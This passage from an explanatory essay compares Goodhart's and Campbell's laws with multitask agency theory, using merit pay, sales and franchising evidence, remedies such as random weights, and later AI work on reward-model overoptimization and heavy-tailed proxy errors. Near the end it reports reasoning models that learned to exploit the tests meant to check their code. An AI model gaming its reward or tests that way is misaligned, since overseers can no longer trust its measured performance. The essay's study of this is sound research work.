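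This gain in science counts against reading Campbell's law as a forecast of harm. It is consistent with the agency model, which predicts such a gain if preparing a maths lesson also makes a science lesson easier to prepare. Spare time alone can't explain the gain, because a teacher who filled idle hours with maths would leave her science teaching unchanged.

The result doesn't establish that the tasks helped each other, either. The researchers measured how much science the pupils knew, whereas the interaction in the model concerns how much effort it takes to teach science. Pupils who read and calculate better can learn more from a science textbook even if their teacher spends less time on science. Suppose that each extra unit of maths and language teaching lowers science learning by 0.5 units because it displaces science teaching, but raises it by 0.7 units because pupils read better. Science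 scores then rise by 0.2 units even though the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's time.

The distinction matters for subjects that depend little on reading, such as music. If lessons in different subjects are easier to prepare together, music might benefit from the bonus too. If the subjects compete for the teacher's time, pupils may get less music while their science scores improve. Researchers could learn which of these happened from timetables and classroom observations, but not from science scores.

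A more recent meta-analysis, *Teacher Merit Pay* (2021) by Lam Pham, Tuan Nguyen and Matthew Springer, combined the results of 37 studies, 26 of them American. In the American studies, merit pay raised test scores by an average of 0.043 standard deviations, though the effect varied with how the scheme worked. This effect is small, and since such schemes usually reward test scores, it is mostly an effect on the proxy. The average cannot show whether teachers neglected other parts of their work.

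### Can a model that allows either sign fail?

A defender of the agency model can say that work on one school subject came at the expense of others in Chicago, helped with them in India and hardly affected them in Kenya. In their review of research on contracts, *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) point out that the model's predictions about how contracts respond to changed conditions "can be signed only in special cases". The direction of a bonus's side effect can count against the model only if someone has measured beforehand how the tasks interact.

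The model can still be tested without knowing the interaction in advance. Some schools would receive a small bonus for maths scores and others a small bonus for science scores, at the same rate per point. According to the model, the maths bonus must change science scores by the same amount, and in the same direction, as the science bonus changes maths scores. For example, if the maths bonus lowers science scores by a tenth of a point, the science bonus must lower maths scores by a tenth of a point.

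The reason is that the teacher chooses her efforts to suit herself. Let V be the most she can get in expected pay minus the cost of her effort, given the two bonus rates α₁ and α₂. (The risk premium does not matter here because her effort doesn't affect it.) If α₁ rises by a tiny amount, V rises by that amount times her average maths score μ₁. She may also adjust her efforts, but since they were already the best for her, a small adjustment makes almost no difference to V. The same is true of science, so

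∂V/∂α₁ = μ₁ and ∂V/∂α₂ = μ₂.

Differentiating the first equation by α₂ and the second by α₁ gives the same second derivative of V, and therefore

∂μ₁/∂α₂ = ∂μ₂/∂α₁.

In the earlier teacher example with θ = ½, a bonus of 0.1 on drill lowers discussion by 0.067, and the same bonus on discussion, if discussion could be measured, would lower drill by the same amount. With θ = −½, each bonus would raise the other activity by 0.067. If a trial found that a maths bonus reduced science scores while a science bonus raised maths scores, the model would be wrong about these teachers whatever the value of θ. The two cross-effects are also equal if pupils' reading helps them with science, because μ₂ can depend on both kinds of teaching. Checking whether they are equal therefore tests the model but doesn't show which explanation of the Indian result is right.

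The Indian scheme rewarded maths and language but never science alone, so it can't supply the comparison. The test is exact only for small bonuses, and it requires a measure of the second task that researchers can attach a bonus to. It tests how the teacher behaves, not whether the school authority chose a sensible bonus. But neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's implies anything like this equality, so a trial of this kind could show the formal model to be wrong.

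### Sales forces and petrol stations

The model also predicts that employers will tie pay less closely to one task when competing tasks are harder to measure. Holmström and Milgrom cited evidence from the electronics industry, where a manufacturer can sell through its own employees or through independent representatives who work on commission. Anderson and Schmittlein (1984), in *Integration of the Sales Force*, had found that firms were more likely to use employees when performance was hard to evaluate. Erin Anderson found the same in *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985), which used data on 13 manufacturers and 159 American sales districts. She concluded that such firms replace commission with supervision.

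This finding supports the multitask model less than it appears to. Anderson and Schmittlein measured how hard evaluation was partly by whether managers agreed that "it is very difficult to measure equitably the results of individual salespeople". That statement is about selling, the task that commission rewards. The older one-task theory also predicts weak incentives when the rewarded task is hard to measure, and Lafontaine and Slade derive the finding from a model with a single kind of effort.

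Another of Anderson's results fits the multitask model better. Manufacturers were more likely to employ their salespeople in districts that demanded a lot of nonselling work. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus for a measured task falls as a competing, unmeasured task becomes more valuable. If the nonselling work competes with selling and is hard to measure, the formula predicts what she found. However, she measured how important this work was, not how hard it was to measure.

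Both studies set out to test transaction cost analysis, an older theory of when firms do work in-house rather than buy it from outsiders, and the results on evaluation supported that theory too. Holmström and Milgrom suggest a second explanation within their own framework. An independent representative can spend his time selling competitors' products, while an employer can forbid its staff to do so. This restriction is more valuable when it is hard to measure how well someone sells, which gives the firm a reason to employ him. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

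Campbell's law makes no clear prediction here. A believer in the law might advise a manufacturer not to pay commission when sales figures leave out much of the job, but the law gives no reason to think that manufacturers already avoid doing so. Campbell's examples were of officials who relied too much on their indicators. The agency model predicts actual contracts because it assumes that employers understand their business and choose contracts well.

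Margaret Slade (1996) tested a different part of the model in *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice*, which examined contracts between oil companies and their petrol stations in Vancouver. Many station operators also repaired cars or ran a convenience store. As Lafontaine and Slade (2013) explain in *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, the operator in Slade's model keeps all the profit from the second activity. If he earns little from petrol and the two activities compete, he will spend most of his time on repairs. The oil company should therefore offer stronger incentives for petrol sales when the second activity is less complementary to them. Repairs complement petrol sales less than a shop does, and Slade found stronger incentives at stations that repaired cars.

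When tasks compete, the model predicts a stronger incentive for the station operator but a weaker bonus for the teacher. This is because the teacher's other task earns her nothing, while the operator's second business already gives him as strong an incentive as possible. So "weaken incentives when tasks compete" is not a general rule of the agency model, and Slade's study provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to measure.

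A simpler model with only one task may also explain her result, since it predicts stronger incentives when the station operator's own effort matters a lot to the business. Lafontaine and Slade's survey uses repair bays, in Slade's study and others, as a sign that it does. A mechanic who runs a garage has more influence over his business than a cashier who collects payment from a kiosk, so the greater importance of his effort could account for at least part of the difference in contracts.

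Studies of other industries also offer some support. Lafontaine and Slade's 2007 review describes research by Pierre Azoulay on drug companies, which contracted out clinical trials that mainly produced data but kept in-house those that also had to produce knowledge. The companies' own employees had flat explicit incentives and some subjective evaluation, in line with the multitask model's predictions for work that is only partly measurable. Clarissa Yeap found that restaurant chains were more likely to own outlets with table service and cooking on the premises. She thought the chains avoided strong incentives where neglect of some tasks could damage the whole brand. However, outlets and trials differ in many ways besides how measurable the work is.

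The evidence is worse for the formula's treatment of risk. In both the one-task and multitask versions, more noise should lead to weaker incentives and so, in franchising and similar industries, to more company-run outlets. Lafontaine and Slade found instead that greater risk went with less company ownership in all but two of the studies they reviewed, and neither exception was statistically significant. They call this pattern robust and unfavourable to the basic agency model.

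They suggest two explanations that would leave the theory mostly intact. Independent owners have more incentive to respond to local conditions, which may make their sales vary more. People who are comfortable with risk may also choose both riskier markets and contracts with stronger incentives. If the first explanation is right, variation in sales is a poor measure of σ², because some of it comes from the agent's own decisions. The second doesn't undermine that measure, but it means that risk aversion, r, differs between the agents being compared, and few of the studies had data on it.

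## What remedies does each framework recommend?

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws describe a problem but include no remedies, so most of the practical advice in this tradition comes from later writers. David Manheim, who co-wrote the four-way taxonomy of Goodhart effects, collects much of it in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023). He does not match his remedies to the four variants, but it is usually clear which variant a remedy could help with.

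### Advice on choosing and using measures

Manheim recommends using several measures. He points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, science, art and physical education don't affect it. Adding even crude measures of those subjects can reduce the pressure to neglect them.

Averaging several measures also helps with regressional Goodhart, because independent errors tend to cancel out. In the earlier example, where goal and noise were both standard normal, an option that scored 4 had an expected true value of 2. If an option averages 4 on four such measures with independent errors, its expected true value is 3.2. A principal who keeps the top 1% of options by this average gets an average true value of 2.38, compared with 1.88 from a single measure. But four exams that all reward the same test-taking tricks share an error that averaging can't remove. Manheim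 similarly points out that testing pupils in more subjects does not stop them from cheating and takes up more class time.

Campbell reported a disagreement about whether several imperfect indicators would help, and the agency model supports the view that they would. In the teacher example with θ = ½ and b₂ = 2, the authority had no measure of discussion, and its best contract was a fixed wage, which gave a surplus of 2.67. Adding a measure of discussion as noisy as the test raises the surplus to 3.60, and adding one with ten times the variance still raises it to 2.85. These figures assume that the new measure costs nothing to collect and is noisy but not distorted.

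Keeping the measure secret is a remedy for adversarial Goodhart, since people can't easily game a measure they don't know. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) report that after the magazine U.S. News published the exact weights behind its ranking of American law schools, some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

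Manheim notes that secrecy works only if people understand the goal without being told the measure. Pupils can prepare for an exam without seeing the questions, but not without knowing the subject. Secrecy also becomes less effective as people infer the measure from who gets rewarded, which is why examiners write new questions every year. Secrecy does not prevent regressional or extremal Goodhart, because the measure itself stays the same.

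The principal can also choose the measure, or the weights on several measures, after the work is done. It can then ignore any measure that people have gamed, and people who expect this have less reason to game one. This again addresses adversarial Goodhart. It may also catch some extremal failures, because a reviewer can notice that a very high score came with a poor result. But feedback comes late, and whoever chooses the weights can favour friends. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping measures from a list announced beforehand, or letting an outsider choose.

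For causal Goodhart, Manheim advises working out how the measure relates to the goal before attaching a reward to it. A teacher might notice that students who ask questions learn more, and base part of the grade on the number of questions asked. Students would then ask pointless questions and hold up the class. Manheim recommends imagining in advance how people could game a proposed measure, which would probably have exposed this problem.

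Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for scoring as high as possible. This limits how far anyone pushes the proxy, so it mainly addresses extremal Goodhart, though it also gives an adversary less to gain. He thinks that salespeople with a fixed target are less likely to steal credit from each other or harass customers. But, as with any threshold bonus, they can stop working once they reach the target.

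A limit can also turn into a target. Manheim's earlier version, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), takes an example from the human-factors specialist Steven Shorrock. Regulators capped airline crews' duty hours, and airlines then scheduled crews as close to the cap as they could. Some crews may have ended up more tired than before the rule.

Finally, the principal can stop rewarding the measure. This removes the pressure behind all four variants, but also loses whatever good the reward was doing. Manheim says that people should not use a metric if the harm from perverse incentives would exceed the benefit of better ones. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a school authority work out whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

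### Changing who owns what and who may do what

The authority can use Holmström and Milgrom's formula to work out how strong the bonus should be: weaker when the tasks compete, zero in a case like the builder's, and stronger when the tasks help each other. The model also offers remedies that keep the measure and change the job.

One remedy in multitask agency theory is to change who owns the equipment. Suppose a driver delivers parcels and also looks after the van. The company can count deliveries, but it can't measure how much value the van loses through careless use. The company bears that loss if it owns the van and employs the driver, whereas a contractor who owns the van bears the loss himself and so has a reason to take care of it.

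Under Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 2, the driver should get a commission on deliveries if he owns the van and a fixed wage if he doesn't. Any commission would lead the employee, who doesn't own the van, to neglect it entirely. The contractor already has every reason to look after his own van, and without a commission he would do nothing else.

Suppose t₁ is attention to deliveries, worth 2√t₁, and t₂ is attention to the van, worth 2√t₂. The driver's cost is ½T² − T, where T is his total attention. On a fixed wage, he volunteers one unit of attention and divides it evenly between the two activities if the company asks, which gives a surplus of 3.33. A contractor who receives the full value of his deliveries puts one unit into each activity, which gives a surplus of 4 before accounting for risk.

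The contractor bears the risk from noise in the delivery figures and from unpredictable changes in the van's value. Contracting is the better arrangement as long as his risk premium is below 0.67. If the risk or his dislike of it is large enough, employment is better, and it remains better at any higher level of risk. The proposition also assumes that both activities matter, so that an employee on a fixed wage who does some of each is worth at least as much as one who does only one.

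Fast food partly fits this account. When Holmström and Milgrom were writing, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. But the proposition also predicts that companies will own more of their outlets where risk is greater, and the studies that Lafontaine and Slade reviewed mostly found the opposite. The link between ownership and strong incentives therefore has better support than the explanation of when a company should own an outlet rather than franchise it.

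Ownership can help only if the unmeasured value sits in something the agent can own, such as a driver's van. A teacher can't own what her pupils have learned. Ownership also doesn't help with unmeasured work that benefits only the principal. An independent sales agent has no reason to spend time promoting a manufacturer's new product if he will not share in its later success.

An employer can also ban activities that compete for its workers' time. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employee divides her time between the company's work, which the company measures imprecisely, and private business such as personal phone calls. The company can forbid a private activity but can't limit how much time she spends on it. This is often realistic, because a ban on personal calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of the day.

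Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the company and t hours of calls are worth 1.5t − ½t² to the employee. If she earns a bonus of α per hour of work, she stays on the phone until another minute of calls is worth no more to her than the bonus for a minute of work, so t = 1.5 − α. The bonus rate also fixes her total hours, so each hour she spends on the phone is one hour less of work for the company.

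With α at 0.7, she makes 0.8 hours of calls. They are worth 0.88 to her and cost the company 0.8, so the company should allow them and can offer a lower salary in return. With α at 0.3, she makes 1.2 hours of calls. They are worth 1.08 to her and cost the company 1.2, so the company should ban them. The calls are of the same kind in both cases, but the weaker bonus leads her to spend too long on them.

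Proposition 3 states that stronger incentives should come with more freedom. A salesperson on commission, for example, can safely have more freedom during the day than an office worker on a salary. Proposition 4 adds that when performance is harder to measure, the company should offer weaker incentives and therefore ban more activities. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, although such rules can have less favorable explanations. They also expect pay to depend more on results for people who work from home.

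Sometimes an employer should ban the more valuable of two kinds of private business. Even if one is worth more than the other for any given amount of time, it may tempt the employee to spend far too long on it. A ban is useless when the employer wants some of the competing activity. A school authority could forbid a teacher to tutor private pupils during the school day, but it could not ban drill to prevent excessive drill, because it wants teachers to do some.

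### Dividing tasks between people

Holmström and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. Their Proposition 5 is that the two should never be jointly responsible for a task, meaning that both are paid according to its result. Suppose two teachers share drill lessons and each gets a bonus of ½ on the results, with rσ² = 1. Each needs the full bonus to keep up her effort, and each bears a risk premium of 0.125, so the authority pays two premiums for the same noise. If it instead gives each teacher sole charge of half the lessons, with the same hours as before, it pays only one teacher for the risk on each lesson. This requires each task to be small enough to assign to one person.

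Under Proposition 6, if two workers put in different total amounts of effort, the employer should give one all the easy-to-measure tasks and the other all the hard-to-measure ones. The ranking of tasks by ease of measurement also accounts for how much time each task needs, because the employer wants as much work as possible for the risk it pays for. The employer can then offer strong incentives for the easy-to-measure work without drawing effort away from the rest.

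In a small example, two teachers each have an effort cost of ½T² − T, where T is total effort. A unit of drill is worth 1. The class needs one unit of discussion, which is worth 2, and any further discussion is worth nothing. The authority can measure only drill, with rσ² = 1.

| Arrangement | Drill | Discussion | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teachers do both, on a fixed wage | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Both teachers do both, with a bonus of ½ on drill | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
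| One drills with a bonus of ½, one leads discussion on a fixed wage | 1.5 | 1 | 4.25 |

When each teacher does both jobs, the bonus triples the amount of drill and eliminates discussion. After the split, it increases drill by half and leaves discussion unchanged. Splitting the jobs without a bonus would gain nothing, because the surplus would still be 4.

The two teachers started out identical, but the one who drills students works harder and has stronger incentives. Under Proposition 7, the best arrangement always includes this kind of inequality if some tasks are harder to measure than others, though that inequality may be hard to justify to teachers.

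Splitting two tasks between workers fails when they are aspects of the same piece of work. Whoever packs an alarm determines both how fast and how carefully it is packed, so a factory can't give speed to one worker and care to another. Hiring an inspector would add a measure of care but leave the packer's job unchanged. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge this limit, saying that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks.

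Dividing the tasks between teachers can also fail when the tasks are separable, because the result assumes that an hour of drill is as tiring as an hour of discussion, however the teacher mixes them. In the earlier example with θ = ½ and b₂ = 2, a teacher on a fixed wage is willing to do 0.67 of each activity, or 1.33 in total, but only 1 if she has a single activity. Two teachers who each do both activities produce a joint surplus of 5.33. If one drills with the best bonus and the other leads discussions, the surplus falls to 4.25. A school should therefore find out whether its teachers like the variety before dividing their work in this way.

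### Secret and random weights

Long before Goodhart's law, Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for civil service selection tests would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would test. Ederer and colleagues also cite Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who in 2004 recommended more randomness in assessing English hospitals because the hospitals were gaming the published indicators.

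Ederer and colleagues tested this advice in a version of Holmström and Milgrom's model. An employee has two tasks, and the employer can measure both but wants a balance between them. Employees differ in which task they find harder, and only the employee knows which it is. The harder task takes λ times as much effort per unit.

If the employer announces how it will pay, it can get an employee to do the task she finds harder only by paying λ times as much for it as for the easier one. But the other kind of employee finds that task easier, so she will choose the same offer and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear pay schemes can get both kinds of employee to do both tasks.

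The employer can instead announce that it will toss a coin after the work is done. One task will then earn the full rate α and the other a lower rate kα, where k is less than 1. An employee who dislikes risk will protect herself by doing some of each. If she does both tasks, the gap between her efforts is

gap = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rα(1 − k)],

where r is again her dislike of risk. She will do both only if k is below 1/λ, which means that the two possible pay schemes have to differ enough to worry her.

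Suppose the harder task costs 20% more, α is 1, and she earns nothing for the task the coin toss doesn't select. If r is 4, she puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. If r is 1, the figures are 0.31 and 0.12. If r is 0.4, she puts no effort into the harder task.

Randomising between two schemes deters gaming only if the employee dislikes risk. An employee who doesn't mind risk cares only about the average of the two schemes, and she can game that average as easily as a published formula. This corrects the common explanation, which Manheim gives, that random weights work by making gaming less rewarding in expectation. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, by contrast, dislike of risk makes ordinary bonuses more expensive.

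It still has to be paid for, since the employer must compensate her for the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that some open scheme is better than the coin toss unless all of the following hold:

- The employer does not know which task the employee finds harder. If it did, it could simply pay more for that task.
- She dislikes risk enough to do some of both tasks.
- The employer's desire for balance is stronger than her preference for one task over the other.

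Even then, the coin toss is not always better. It is most likely to be better when she only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when she strongly dislikes risk and the measures have little noise. It also does well when the errors in the two measures are closely correlated.

Randomising the weights doesn't help when a task can't be measured. If a coin toss selects classroom discussion and the authority has no way to assess it, the authority has no basis for setting pay. Randomising is more attractive when the employer could measure either task but can't afford to measure both. A factory, for example, might draw lots after the shift to decide whether to count the units or inspect them for faults. Bentham's examiners were in a similar position, because they could not test the whole syllabus.

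Ederer and colleagues assume that the employer can't split the job between two people, so their remedy is for cases where Proposition 6 doesn't apply. They also consider only linear pay schemes. In principle, some complicated but fully public formula would always do better than the coin toss, but employees might not understand it.

They also considered letting the employer choose between the two schemes after seeing the results, as in Manheim's advice on later review. In their model this does at least as well as the coin toss, because the employee expects to be paid less for whichever task she has overdone. The model leaves out favouritism, Manheim's main worry about such discretion.

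### Which framework leads to which remedy

| | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Both frameworks | More measures | Errors and loopholes that differ between measures |
| | Weaker rewards, or none | In the model, tasks that compete |
| | Random weights, or weights chosen later | For random weights, the three conditions above |
| Agency model only | A stronger bonus | A measured task that makes the unmeasured one easier |
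| | Giving the agent ownership | Unmeasured value in something he can own, and limited risk |
| | Bans on outside activities | Activities that the employer can detect and does not want |
| | One person responsible per task | Small tasks that the employer can hand over whole |
| | Splitting jobs by ease of measurement | Separable tasks, and workers who don't mind the loss of variety |
| Taxonomy only | Correcting high scores for noise | A good estimate of how noisy they are |
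| | Checking what causes the proxy to rise | Evidence about causes, not only correlations |
| | Staying within the range where someone has checked the proxy | Some independent way to check the goal |

The agreement on the first group of remedies is not entirely independent, since Manheim's 2018 version cites Holmström and Milgrom's article. The remedies that only the multitask model produces mostly change who does which work, who owns what, or what people are allowed to do. Someone who thinks of proxy failure as a problem with a measure has little reason to consider them.

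The taxonomy's own remedies are for a principal who doesn't know all the relevant functions, whereas the principal in the agency model does. Manheim warns against extending a correlation to extreme cases, and the obvious precaution is to move in small steps and check the goal after each one. Researchers take a similar precaution when they stop training an AI system early or penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point.

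In the earlier homework example, where the data stopped at two hours a week, a school that tried four hours would expect 4 units of learning but get 3.2. That shortfall would be reason enough not to go straight to 20 hours. Small steps give less protection against a change of regime, because results may look normal until a step crosses the boundary.

This precaution also applies to the model's remedies. A delivery company that turns all its employees into contractors on full commission relies on estimates of how they will behave under incentives it has never used. Starting with a few drivers and inspecting their vans after six months would be safer.

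## What AI research has grown out of Goodhart's law?

Moving in small steps works only if someone can measure performance on the goal after each step. In AI training the goal is often human judgement, which is expensive to collect. Since 2022 several groups have therefore tried to predict how far a developer can optimize a proxy before performance on the goal declines. They mostly start from Goodhart's law and make little use of agency economics.

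### Measuring the downturn

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. Finding out when this training stops helping would normally take many more human comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They could then score any answer with both a proxy and the gold model, whose score represented the goal.

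They pushed on the proxy in the same two ways as Wang and colleagues did later, by keeping the top-scoring of n answers (best-of-n sampling) and by reinforcement learning. Either way, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / Q(y)],

where Q(y) is the original probability of answer y and P(y) is the new one. KL is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

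With d as the square root of KL, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from where it started:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b come from the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes the initial gain and b the later loss. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, about 61% of the gain remains at twice the peak distance. The distances are not comparable between methods, though, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

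Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula thus gave them a prediction in advance, which Goodhart's law alone could not have done. They also found that larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell less. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the proxy, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

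The formulas came from trial and error. Goodhart's law gave the effect a name, and the four-way taxonomy was applied afterwards to interpret the curves. If regressional Goodhart were the only problem, with a normally distributed goal and well-behaved noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. It fell, so something else had to be involved. Gao and colleagues expect that this was mostly extremal Goodhart, which they connect with b. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They connect a with regressional Goodhart, and expect causal Goodhart to look much the same in their data.

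The experiments test only whether a purely regressional explanation can account for the results. They don't check that b measures extremal failure, and independent noise could also have caused the fall if it produced extreme values often enough. The gold model is only a stand-in, so the curves don't measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their GPT-3 series models could not deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warned that the curves might break down for models that could. Later models have come closer to doing this. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which reasoning models learned to exploit the tests meant to check their code. A downturn is not inevitable, since true quality levelled off without a significant fall in one of the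 training runs described earlier.

### A geometric explanation

The curves show that performance on the goal turns down, but not why. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 machine-learning conference paper, offers an explanation for small artificial environments, such as grids for a simulated agent to cross. The researchers drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the goal, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies that ranged from close to the goal to distant from it. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the goal rose and then fell.

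That percentage depends on which environments and rewards the researchers sampled, and it counts any fall, however small, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that a commercial AI system will go wrong. The experiments do show that the rise and fall can happen without a learned reward model, a language model or any noise in the proxy.

The explanation describes a policy, meaning the agent's way of behaving, by how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a policy can be treated as a point in space and a reward function as a direction. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face. After that, training can raise the proxy further only by moving the policy along that face, which may take it away from the goal.

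The teacher's timetable can illustrate this. Suppose each unit of drill takes twice as much time as a unit of discussion, so that discussion + 2 × drill cannot exceed 4. The school starts with 2 units of discussion and no drill. The goal is the sum of discussion and drill, but the proxy counts only drill.

| | Drill (the proxy) | Discussion | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Timetable full | 1 | 2 | 3 |
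| Maximum drill | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At first the teacher fills free periods with drill, and the value of the goal rises. Once the timetable is full, each further unit of drill removes two units of discussion, and the value of the goal falls back to where it started.

The angle between goal and proxy is 45 degrees throughout. In the simple form of Baker's model given earlier, the goal never falls at that angle, however strong the incentives, because nothing limits the agent's actions and no action makes another harder. In the reinforcement-learning setting, limits on what is possible change the agent's direction. These limits have the same effect as effort substitution in the multitask model, so the angle alone is not enough to predict the damage, as Budde found for tasks that interact.

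The researchers took their hypothesis from Goodhart's law, which they read as predicting that the goal will rise and then fall, and their explanation from the geometry of optimisation. They did not get either from Baker, and they cite neither him nor Holmström and Milgrom.

### When to stop

The same geometry leads to a rule for stopping training early. The developer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal, but doesn't need to know the goal's direction. The rule stops training once the path has turned so far from the proxy that performance on some goal within that limit would start to fall. This happens when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below the sine of the maximum angle times the length of the proxy vector.

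In the timetable example, the proxy vector has length 1 and the sine of 45 degrees is 0.71. While there are free periods, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance. Once the timetable is full, a gain of 1 in drill comes with a loss of 2 in discussion. That is a distance of 2.24, so the proxy gains only 0.45 per unit, which is below 0.71. Under the rule, the school therefore stops when the timetable is full.

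But the school would stop at the same point if discussion were harmful and the goal were drill minus discussion, which is also at 45 degrees to the proxy. The goal would then be −1 at the stopping point, but would have reached 2 if the school had carried on. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Most runs would not have had a fall, so stopping them early could not help. The rule makes sense when a fall would do great harm, but it no longer protects against one if the developer has set the limit on the angle too low.

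### Normal and power-law errors

The timetable example has no randomness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add an independent random error to the goal and ask whether the slogan is true. The answer depends on how thick the tails of the goal and the error are.

An example shows how large the difference can be. Let the goal be standard normal, and compare two kinds of error. One is standard normal too. The other has the density

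f(x) = (2/π) / (1 + x²)²,

which for large x falls as a power of x, roughly as 1/x⁴. Both errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 either way.

| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

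With the normal error, the expected goal is again half the score. With the power-law error, it peaks at a score of about 3 and then declines, and for large scores it is roughly 4 divided by the score. An employer who knew this would prefer a candidate who scored 3 to one who scored 10.

The reason is that, with a power-law error, a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from a high goal. A goal of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a goal of 0, while a power-law error of 10 is only about 15 times less likely than an error of 5. So a score of 10 almost certainly comes from an option with an ordinary goal and a huge error. About one option in 4,500 scores above 10 with the power-law error, compared with about one in a trillion with the normal error.

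El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide to how selective a principal can be when the goal is bounded and the error has a thick tail. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, keeping fewer than about half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would rule out most competitive hiring, but they don't apply generally. In another of their examples, the goal and the error both have power-law tails, with the error's thicker, and harm appears only when the principal keeps about one option in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, very high proxy scores are excellent evidence that the options are very good.

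El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that algorithms that change their own environment are especially likely to produce thick-tailed errors. In a small simulation, a recommender system chose content for a user whose tastes drifted towards what it had already shown, and the measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting gave 56,539. They offer this only as an illustration, since they built the simulation to contain a feedback loop.

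The definition of strong Goodhart varies between papers. In the power-law example above, higher scores go with lower goal values among the top options, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, the same example is only weak Goodhart, because the expected goal value falls back to its average of 0 and not to its minimum.

### When the error depends on the goal

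These results depend heavily on the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases, the goal averages 1 and can't be negative. The error has a power-law tail, with density falling as 1/x^b, but tends to be largest when the goal is small. Selecting for a high proxy score m then drives the expected goal towards its minimum of zero, at a rate of 1/m^(b−1). At a score of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5. The thinner tail lowers the expected goal more, the reverse of the pattern for independent errors, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a poor option.

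Dependence between the goal and the error can make a proxy fail even without a thick tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a case where the goal is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for options whose goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all other options. The proxy is right on average at every level of the goal. But nearly all the options with very high scores are middling ones with large positive errors, because errors that large are much more common than goal values that large. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected goal tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, since middling options with a goal near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but they are right that the goal stops improving however hard the principal selects.

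To judge whether a proxy is safe, a principal would therefore have to know how its errors behave at each level of the goal, including levels that rarely occur. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, has since examined the role of causality.

### Penalties for moving too far

In RLHF, developers usually penalize drifting too far by subtracting a multiple of KL from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given KL. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training setup.

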